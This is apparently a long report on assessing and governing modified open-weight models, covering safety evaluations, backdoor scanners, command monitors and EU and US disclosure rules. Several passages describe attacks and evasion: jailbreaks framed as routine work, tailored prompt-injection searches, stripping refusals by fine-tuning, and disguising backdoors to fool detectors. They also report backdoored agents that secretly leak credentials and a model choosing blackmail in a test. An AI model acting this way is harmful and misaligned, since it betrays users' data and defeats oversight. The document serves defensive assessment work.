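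When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak (a trick for getting around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks of developing a working attack, presented as an ordinary programming agent would receive them. The clinic's testers should therefore also present dangerous requests as routine work, for instance as a repeat prescription with ten times the normal dose.

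CAISI also placed hidden instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents to see whether an agent would follow them instead of its user. None of 31 publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. The search needed more rounds to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. Testing a product only against published attacks may therefore miss its vulnerability to tailored ones.

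Persistence also matters, because a trick that works in only 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries.

A refusal does not show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The vendor has the weights, so it can fine-tune a copy to stop refusing and then ask again. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. The vendor would have to keep the copy on an isolated machine and delete it afterwards. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

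The tests should also look like real work. For example, a nurse's hurried, misspelled question is less likely to give the test away than a polished one. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's responses by hand, and in every one the model stated that it was being tested. In 42 it gave the exact name of the test. Recognising a test did not reliably make the model behave well. In the setup without a filter, it recognised the blackmail scenario as a test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of the runs.

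### Scanning the weights for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, which found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs, needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write freely under 510 different settings, in the hope that it repeats the poisoned examples it memorised.
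2. Look for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while reading the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from its usual ones.
4. Take the ten most suspicious fragments and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

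The five misses occurred mainly because the scanner either did not isolate the trigger from the recurring text or did not rank it among the top ten. The scanner found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make inexact versions of the trigger less revealing. They also did not test triggers that depend on a prompt's subject. A model's free writing may rarely mention such a subject, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found with a trigger about a fictional franchise.

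An assessor who knows the base model can look at what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the base's weights from the suspect's and break the difference for each layer into its strongest directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed what the layer writes to the model's working state, and σᵢ is the strength of that change. To translate a direction into words, the method multiplies it by a matrix that approximates the effect of all later layers, then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token. The result ranks the whole vocabulary. If someone trained the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top.

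In one experiment, researchers built five kinds of backdoor into a model with 4 billion weights, and trained one kind in two ways. They also made a version of each of the six resulting models that was designed to leave no trace in ordinary answers. The best detection method, which compares a model's weights with those of a reference model, ranked a word connected with the backdoor in its top ten, out of more than 72,000, in 11 of the 12 cases. Methods that compare outputs or internal activity did well on the plain backdoors but poorly on the versions designed to leave no trace. However, rearranging the model's internal units, which need not change its behaviour, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. Assessors should therefore use both approaches, although an attacker might evade both by combining the two disguises.

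These figures are not ordinary detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, whereas an assessor would have to notice it in a list. They also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger itself ranked it as highly in these controls as in the backdoored models. A suspicious word in the list therefore does not prove tampering, but it is a reason to test that word.

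False alarms can also depend on how the developer trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based detector that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Rescaling the weight differences removed the false alarms and kept the detections. But an assessor who does not know how a model was trained cannot tell whether a published false-alarm rate applies to it.

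Assessors can also try to provoke the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that send the user's passwords and other credentials to an attacker once the date reaches a certain year, without mentioning it in their replies. Eighteen standard benchmarks showed no sign of this. At a very high sampling temperature, the agents issued the harmful command in 2–4% of ordinary requests, even without the trigger. A clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. However, the researchers knew which command to look for.

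An assessor who has only a model's outputs has weaker evidence. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. The method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and raised false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. If the rounds were independent, an assessor would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, and a clean model would have about a 21% chance of raising a false alarm in the same number of rounds. The rates varied widely between models, so these figures are only a rough guide.

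*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, with a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. In its tests, the assessor knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found one, and found general jailbreaks instead. A simple search succeeded wherever the backdoor itself worked. It tried each of about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour.

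The researchers had put the true trigger in the list, which gave the look-up a large advantage that a real assessor would not have. The look-up also takes about 3.6 million model responses. Trying every pair of those tokens would take 24,000 times as many, so finding a trigger of even two unrelated words this way would be impractical. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious.

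| Method | What the assessor needs | Detection | False alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 36 of 41 with fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | None in 13 clean models | Triggers based on subject or context |
| Comparing weights with the base (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of both models | Related word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases | No overall rate | Backdoors hidden by rearranging the weights |
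| High-temperature sampling (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and a way to recognise the harmful act | Harmful command in 2–4% of requests | None in 12,000 requests | Acts that nobody recognises as harmful |
| Feeding answers back | Outputs | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds | Most triggers in a short test |
| Looking up tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Control over prompts, and a list containing the trigger | Every effective trigger on the list | Varied with the model | Any trigger not on the list |

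Researchers disagree about whether anyone can search for backdoors without knowing what the attacker wanted. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this is impossible for a well-designed backdoor. A model that switches to Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has behaviour much like a backdoor, and a search for every such response would produce many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample because it reconstructs triggers without information about the attacker's aim. But its last step used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so somebody still had to decide which changes in behaviour counted as harmful. The clinic's vendor can make its own short list of harms to look for, such as dangerous doses, leaked records and help with poisoning.

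These detection rates do not apply directly to the vendor's file, because the researchers did not test quantized merges. The vendor could instead scan the two fine-tuned parents, since it can compare each of them with the laboratory's original. These scans would miss anything the hobbyist or the repackager added.

### Permissions and monitoring

Limiting what a product can do prevents some harms even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. The vendor can run the assistant on a computer with no outside connection, let it read the guidelines but not change them, and give it one patient's record at a time. A hidden command to upload records would then fail, as would a letter from one patient worded to extract another's details. The vendor should also prevent the assistant from sending its own drafts. These limits do not protect against wrong advice that a member of staff believes.

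Agents need more supervision because they take actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks every command before it runs. A small, fast classifier labels each command safe, suspicious or critical, and a language model then uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the critical ones. On 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every harmful one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The recommended version's average delay was about half a second.

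That trial used only one harmful command, repeated in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate may not extend to other attacks. False alarms could also wear down reviewers. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would raise about 173 false alarms for each real one.

For the clinic, monitoring mostly means rechecking answers. If a pharmacist reviews 100 randomly chosen answers a month and finds no dangerous error in a year, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the rate of dangerous errors, with 95% confidence. Unlike the 500 prompts, these answers come from real use, but the results can be pooled only while the product stays the same.

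### Retesting after changes

Assessors should test again after any change to an entry in the version record, including changes to the instructions or the guidelines, and after a report of a flaw in one of the earlier models. They can easily repeat the paired comparison, using the previous version of the product in place of the base model.

If the vendor edits the assistant's instructions until it passes all 500 prompts, the results no longer predict how it will answer new ones. The vendor should keep a separate set of prompts that its engineers never see, and use it only for the final decision.

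### What outside evaluators have learned about open models

Independent evaluations show how much people can find out about a model they did not make. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

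A company that builds on DeepSeek can use these results to decide which protections to add, even without knowing why the model is weak. However, the results come from an interested party. Part of CAISI's job is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and the announcement quotes the US Secretary of Commerce calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI publishes its methods, so others can check its work.

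CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2 is more favourable to a Chinese model in places, which is some evidence against simple bias. CAISI completed it 22 days after the model's release and rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model then available. It compared the model with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine capability benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public test of fixing software, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap may be larger on the private test because that test separates the models better, or because GLM-5.2 saw some of the public questions in training. An outsider with only public benchmarks could not have noticed the larger gap.

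GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models on sensitive biology questions. CAISI measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. It ran an 8-bit version of the model on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. In one benchmark, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break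 into. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 of its 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall ability in this area rests on a single benchmark. They used a simulated network with no active defenders. They also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, so the comparison does not show what a member of the public could get those models to do. The assessment relied on existing tests. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new ones.

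There is less official evidence on Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2. In late 2025 CAISI tested an earlier relative, Kimi K2 Thinking, and published results on its capabilities and political censorship but not on its refusals. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, so an assessor who tested only in English would have missed most of this agreement. Outside researchers later evaluated Kimi K2.5 itself in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, April 2026), which Agarwal cites. Cursor had confirmed in March that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, so customers who looked for an outside safety evaluation on the day they learned this would not have found that paper.

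All these evaluations tested models as their makers released them, so someone who fine-tunes Kimi K3 has to treat the results like any other upstream result. The evaluators also learned almost nothing about the models' training data.

### What different organisations can do

The entries in this table are judgments based on what each method requires.

| Practice | Small firm | Large firm | Government institute |
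|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with the base | Hundreds of prompts, one or two expert markers | Thousands of prompts, many experts | Yes, including private tests |
| Attacks on the product | A few days with known methods | A permanent team | Tailored attacks and simulated networks |
| Backdoor scans | Published tools, on small models | Several methods, plus clean reference models | The same, and possibly unpublished methods |
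| Limits on permissions | Yes | Yes, though harder in complex products | Can recommend them |
| Information from upstream developers | Whatever they publish | More, through contracts | More, through agreements with developers |

A small firm can do more testing than it might expect. Agarwal worked alone and published an audit two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The audit used public test questions, with other companies' models as judges. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access to its models because the test questions about biology looked like prohibited use, a problem that a government institute is less likely to face.

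Some methods are impractical for a small firm. Pallakonda and colleagues also detected their backdoor by measuring how far the weights had moved from the base model, but to interpret the distance they had to train a clean model in the same way as the suspect model. They consider this practical for platforms that share models, but not for ordinary users. The method also depends on the publisher describing the training truthfully.

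A government institute can test the most dangerous capabilities and publish the results, but it will not test the clinic's assistant. The small vendor should probably spend its limited time comparing the assistant with its base model and restricting the assistant's permissions, because both concern its particular product. It can get information about the original model from whoever has already tested it.

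### Recording residual uncertainty and deciding

An entry in the final record needs more than the word "unknown". It should state what the vendor tried, what that test could not have detected, what limits the harm, and what new information would reopen the question. Three entries for the assistant might read:

| Open question | Evidence | What remains possible | Limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
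| How often does it give a wrong dose? | No errors in 3,000 realistic questions | An error rate of up to 0.1%, or 50 a year | A pharmacist checks every dose |
| Did anyone plant a backdoor? | Clean scans of both parent models | A backdoor of another kind, or one added during merging or quantization | No outside connection, one record at a time |
| What did the conversations contain? | No reply from the developer; no excess of home remedies in tests | Biases that nobody thought to test | Staff review every draft; monthly rechecks |

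If the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, as in the earlier example, up to five wrong doses a year could still get through. The clinic has to decide whether that is tolerable for the drugs it prescribes. The vendor should give the clinic that figure instead of saying that the assistant passed 3,000 tests.

The vendor can accept the product for its full intended use if the worst outcome that remains possible is tolerable. If that outcome is tolerable only when the product has fewer permissions or tasks, the vendor should restrict it accordingly. The vendor should reject the model if a severe harm remains possible and the vendor can neither estimate its likelihood nor limit its effects, but a missing fact alone does not require rejection.

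The decision about the assistant depends largely on the 30 answers that became unsafe. If nearly all were replies to dangerous requests that no member of staff would make, the vendor could restrict the assistant to staff questions, keep the pharmacist's check and not have it draft replies to patients, whose letters might contain such requests. If several were wrong doses, the vendor should reject the merge. The laboratory's original model gave 25 more safe answers on the same prompts, and its history involves four fewer parties unknown to the vendor.

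## Who must disclose what, and the dispute over disclosure

The vendor of the clinic's assistant had to test for several things that the earlier developers could easily have told it. Whether the law requires them to share this information depends on the country, the licence and how much computing power each developer used. The European Union has had detailed rules since 2025. US politicians have mostly debated whether companies should reveal that a model comes from China.

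### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of these duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. The provider can be based outside the EU. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that uploading a model to a public repository counts as supplying it, and that the provider is the developer, not the platform hosting the model.

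According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly 10²³ operations, so the clinic's original model would almost certainly qualify. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could do serious harm across the EU, and imposes further duties on its provider.

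| Recipient | What the provider must supply | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators, on request | Architecture, training process, data for training and testing, computing power, energy use | Yes |
| Downstream developers | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type, origin and curation of the data | Yes |
| The public | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content | No |
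| The Commission, for models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and reports of serious incidents | No |

Article 53 contains the duties in the first three rows. Annex XI lists what providers must include in the file for regulators, and Annex XII lists what they must include in the file for downstream developers. The developers' file must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII does not list safety test results. Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial tests, but they do not have to include the results in the developers' file.

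A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the EU drew up with companies and outside experts. A company that does not follow the Code must find another way to show that it complies. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, on which the company records details such as the model's purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) find that the form largely follows the two annexes, so it adds little to what downstream developers already receive.

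The exemption for open-source models probably matters most to small vendors. A provider does not have to prepare either file if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, does not charge for it, and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Published weights contain no readable record of how the model was made, although the Commission justifies the exemption by reasoning that open models are already transparent. If the clinic's original model is exempt, the vendor is entitled to little more than the public summary of its training content.

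Some open-weight models may not qualify. Two committees of the US House of Representatives note in a report on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which seems hard to reconcile with a free licence. The hobbyist who merged two models may have no duties, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

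These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model withdrawn. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

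The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for downstream developers to report a provider that has not met its obligations. The clinic's vendor could use this channel to complain about missing documentation, but only if the provider had a duty to supply it.

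### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The law firm CMS explains in CMS's *General-purpose AI models* that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission's guidelines offer an indicator. If the original training took C₀ operations and the modification took C₁, the modifier becomes a provider when

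C₁ / C₀ > 1/3.

If s is the base model's share of the total computing, then C₁/C₀ = (1 − s)/s, which exceeds the one-third threshold whenever s is below 75%. Cursor's vice president put the base model's share of Composer 2 at about 25%, which gives a ratio of about 0.75/0.25 = 3, nine times the threshold. If his figure referred only to pretraining, the exact ratio is unknown but very probably still above one third. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, would therefore count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU if it offers the model there.

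The Commission asks such a provider to document only the changes it made and the new training data it used. Anysphere could hardly do that without naming Kimi K2.5, so regulators at least could have learned the name. But Anysphere would not have to document Moonshot's work. If Kimi K2.5 qualified for the open-source exemption, Moonshot would not have to prepare technical documentation for it either, and the record of Composer 2 would leave out how Kimi K2.5 was made. The duties were already in force when Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, although the Commission could not yet impose fines.

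The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the guidelines provide fixed thresholds for modifiers who do not know how much computing the original model took. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

Nobody who modified the clinic's model would come close. If the laboratory trained the original on 15 trillion tokens and the medical developer fine-tuned it on 100 million, the fine-tuning took about 1/150,000 of the original computing. Merging and quantization involve almost no training. Yet each of these steps can weaken refusals, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to the effect on safety. In a more extreme case from the House report, described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), testers spent an estimated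 $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without an excessive burden. A modification that uses little compute but removes safeguards might still meet the underlying test of significant change, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the threshold as the point at which modifiers become providers, so a developer below it could reasonably assume that the duties do not apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

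### What the developer of a recruitment system still lacks

The EU's documentation rules matter most to developers who must prove that their own product is safe. Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the example of a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and shortlist them for a recruiter. The AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so their developers must show that they manage risks, use suitable data and achieve adequate accuracy, even when another company's model produces the scores.

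The researchers turned these requirements into questions for the developer. One is whether the developer can see the whole calculation behind an applicant's score, including the part that the third party's model performs. If that model is closed, the developer may have little to offer except the third party's model card. With an open model, the developer could also investigate which details in a CV affected the score.

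Regulators can obtain a detailed account of the training process, including the reasons for the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. Downstream developers receive only a high-level description, and the supplier can withhold trade secrets from it. Suppose the system gives women lower scores than men with the same experience. The developer can discover this by submitting pairs of invented CVs, but it cannot learn from the description whether the supplier saw the same bias in its own tests or which stage of training might have caused it. The employer using the system must also explain the system's role to any rejected applicant who asks, and has to rely on what the developer knows.

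Punzi and colleagues base this on a legal analysis and a simplified example. They do not show that any developer has failed to comply because a supplier withheld information. Thorough tests of the finished system might satisfy a regulator. There is also time to fill the gap, because the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, until 2 December 2027.

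### American proposals about Chinese models

In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote first to Anysphere, about Composer 2, and to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), accuses Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models and repackaging them without the original safeguards. In July the chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash.

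Their report of 20 November warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, a Qwen-based assistant at Airbnb handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It estimated that it could replace most of them almost immediately but might need six months to replace one embedded in a larger system.

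The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), but none of these is law.

Congress has also advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to *GT Voice* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of using models from foreign adversaries. The commentary attributes the bill to American anxiety about Chinese progress. Publicising the models' risks could help an assessor who knows which model a product contains, but it would not identify the model.

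On 20 November Reuters reported that White House officials were considering going further, with a rule requiring companies to state on their websites if they use Chinese models. According to the report, republished by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the rule is meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without restricting it. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb responded that it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses the few Chinese ones only through approved American hosts. The Chinese embassy objected to the politicisation of trade and technology.

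American officials may know less about these models than the proposals suggest. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that the administration's voluntary safety review for new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. The exclusion would cover American open models as well as Chinese ones.

### What a country of origin tells an assessor

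Knowing that a model comes from China helps an assessor choose tests, such as the politically sensitive prompts that CrowdStrike used, and lets a buyer apply a policy on foreign suppliers. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, cites CAISI's tests and describes the safeguards of Chinese models as consistently weak, which is a reason to test refusals carefully. But CAISI's results differ between Chinese models, so a test of the particular model is better evidence than the record of other Chinese models.

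A label naming a model's country of origin leaves out its training data, later modifications and safety tests. It also combines two separate concerns. The first is whether a foreign company can see customers' data, which depends mainly on who runs the model, so Airbnb's use of American hosting providers is a reasonable answer. The second is how the model behaves. Changing the host does not remove a bias or a backdoor from the weights, so John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was right to tell Reuters that some risks remain when American companies run Chinese models on their own computers.

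Some models do not fit a national label. DeepSeek's Llama-based model, for instance, was built on an American model and trained on the outputs of a Chinese teacher model. American officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Thomson Reuters uses a version of the Chinese model Qwen that it has "substantially retrained". A disclosure rule would have to specify whether the nationality of the base model, the teacher or the last developer counts. A rule that counted only the last developer would classify Composer 2 as American.

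A label might also mislead buyers about products without one. The clinic's vendor could conclude that its product needs no label because the original model was American, even though the vendor does not know who wrote the training conversations. It would be more useful to require the name and version of every known base model and teacher, and a statement of which ones are unknown. An assessor can use a model's name to look up its country, documentation and any published tests, but cannot find the documentation or tests from the country alone.

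### How widely developers should disclose

One argument for public disclosure is that the developer of an open model does not know who will use it, and a user two steps down the chain does not know whom to ask. If 1,000 firms each spend 40 hours trying to reconstruct a model's history, they spend 40,000 hours on work that the developer could have saved them by publishing its records once. Public records also let researchers find flaws that neither the developer nor its customers thought to look for, and nobody has to trust the developer's choice of auditor. An outsider publicly identified the base model of Composer 2.

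Supporters of confidential disclosure reply that the most useful information is often the least suitable to publish. A prompt that reveals a backdoor would help attackers use it, and a company that has to publish every failed test may run fewer tests. Auditors or major customers could see such prompts and test results after signing a confidentiality agreement. The EU treats its regulators' file in a similar way. The main weakness of these arrangements is that they exclude anyone without a contract, including the clinic's vendor. An auditor who saw the evidence could publish a conclusion, but the vendor could not use it to decide how to test a model that others had since modified.

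Companies also have serious reasons to keep their methods secret. A developer that releases its weights may have no advantage left except its choice of data and its training methods. If it had to publish those, it might invest less in careful data selection or stop releasing weights. Attackers could also use detailed descriptions of data sources to work out where to plant poisoned documents, and a list of a safeguard's weaknesses would help people bypass it.

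Much of the dispute is about whether useful disclosure would reveal these secrets. Some disclosures plainly would not, because a rival gains little from learning the name of a base model, the method of quantization or the languages in which a developer tested refusals. Disclosing the exact mixture of training data might, but the evidence is thin on both sides. IBM publishes far more about its data than its competitors and remains in business, but one company's experience does not establish how much disclosure would hurt the others. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale, which suggests that the know-how is valuable. However, the alleged copying used the models' outputs, so secrecy about training data did not prevent it.

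The two sides also disagree about whether anyone reads what developers publish, a question that Chae and colleagues raise about model cards. Developers might sensibly publish names, versions, known limitations and the conditions of safety tests, and give the data sources and dangerous prompts confidentially to auditors. Regulators could check a sample of the public statements against the confidential records, which would make it riskier to publish false information.

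### Which developers should have the duties

Only upstream developers can record some facts, such as what they put into the training data and which tests the model failed. Voluntary practice gives little reason to expect them to disclose these facts unprompted. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

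But an upstream developer cannot foresee every use. The laboratory behind the clinic's model did not know that someone would merge two versions of it, or that a nurse would ask the merged model about doses. This is the best argument for putting duties on downstream developers, who choose the use, earn money from it and can restrict what the product does. They can also test the product itself, which is necessary because modification can invalidate the upstream results. A law that held only the laboratory responsible would give the vendor little reason to run those tests.

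As the recruitment example shows, if the duties fall only on the last developer, it becomes responsible for facts that another company holds and has no strong reason to share. Supporters of upstream duties assume that the important facts arise during training, while supporters of downstream duties assume that they arise in use. The tests of modified models support both assumptions. It seems reasonable to require each developer to record its own work, as the Commission asks of large modifiers, and the last developer to test the result. The weakness is that small modifiers in the middle escape the EU's duties even when their changes have a large effect on safety.

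Platforms could fill part of this gap. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the US Commerce Department could require model repositories to document provenance and scan for known signs of poisoning. A repository could also refuse to publish a derived model until the uploader named its base model or declared it unknown. This would take a hobbyist a minute, but an uploader could still give a false answer.

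Developers of open-weight models object to restrictions for reasons besides their own costs. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August compares open-weight models to open-source software, which gave generations of engineers a shared foundation. It argues that open models encourage competition and give people more control over the technology they use. Open models also benefit safety research, since anyone can test the weights without asking permission. Duties designed for large companies could stop university groups and unpaid volunteers from releasing models.

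Some also argue that strict domestic rules would strengthen foreign developers. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes Chinese models as the global default among open-weight models in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, and calls for a safe harbour that would give developers of open models legal protection. The House chairmen partly agree. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledge that companies choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and flexibility, and they want better American alternatives as well as safeguards.

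The opposing argument is that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that removing a model's safeguards can cost very little. Whether this justifies restrictions depends on how much harm the model would enable beyond what other models already allow, which varies with its capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes basing each decision about openness on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, so that developers could share more capable models under suitable conditions.

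This dispute is mostly about whether developers should release weights, though, and less about whether they should describe them. The case for open models depends on people being able to inspect and adapt them, which is easier with a record of the training data. Requiring developers to name the base model, list known flaws and state what they don't know would not restrict anyone's use of the weights. The objection about cost remains, but using a short form and exempting non-commercial developers from the longer ones would answer most of it.

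### What contracts can secure

Where the law does not require disclosure, a customer can ask for it in a contract. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues, the Office has not yet published any. Meanwhile, developers can adapt the clauses that a group of public buyers drafted with the Commission's support, or sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a professional association.

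A useful contract might contain the following clauses.

| Clause | Benefit to the customer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names and versions of all known base models and teachers | It can look up their documentation and tests | The supplier may not know the whole chain |
| All safety test results, including failures, in confidence | It can aim its own tests better | Later modifications may change the results |
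| Notice of changes to a hosted model, with the old version kept available for 90 days | It has time to retest | The supplier may make a change without giving notice |
| Prompt warnings about newly discovered flaws | It can restrict the product quickly | The supplier may not hear of the flaw |
| Compensation if the training data turns out to be unlawful | It recovers some of its losses | The supplier may be unable to pay |

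These clauses bind only the companies that sign them. A supplier that built on someone else's model can promise to pass on what it receives, but it cannot force an earlier developer to answer. A promise that the training data contains no patient records gives the supplier a financial reason to check, but it does not remove any records that are there.

Buyers' bargaining power also varies. A bank that spends millions with a model developer can ask for a meeting with its engineers, while a clinic that pays a monthly subscription usually has to accept the standard terms. Small buyers could improve their position by negotiating as a group. Fifty clinics asking for the same list of base models and known flaws would be harder to ignore than one, and each vendor would have to prepare its answer only once.

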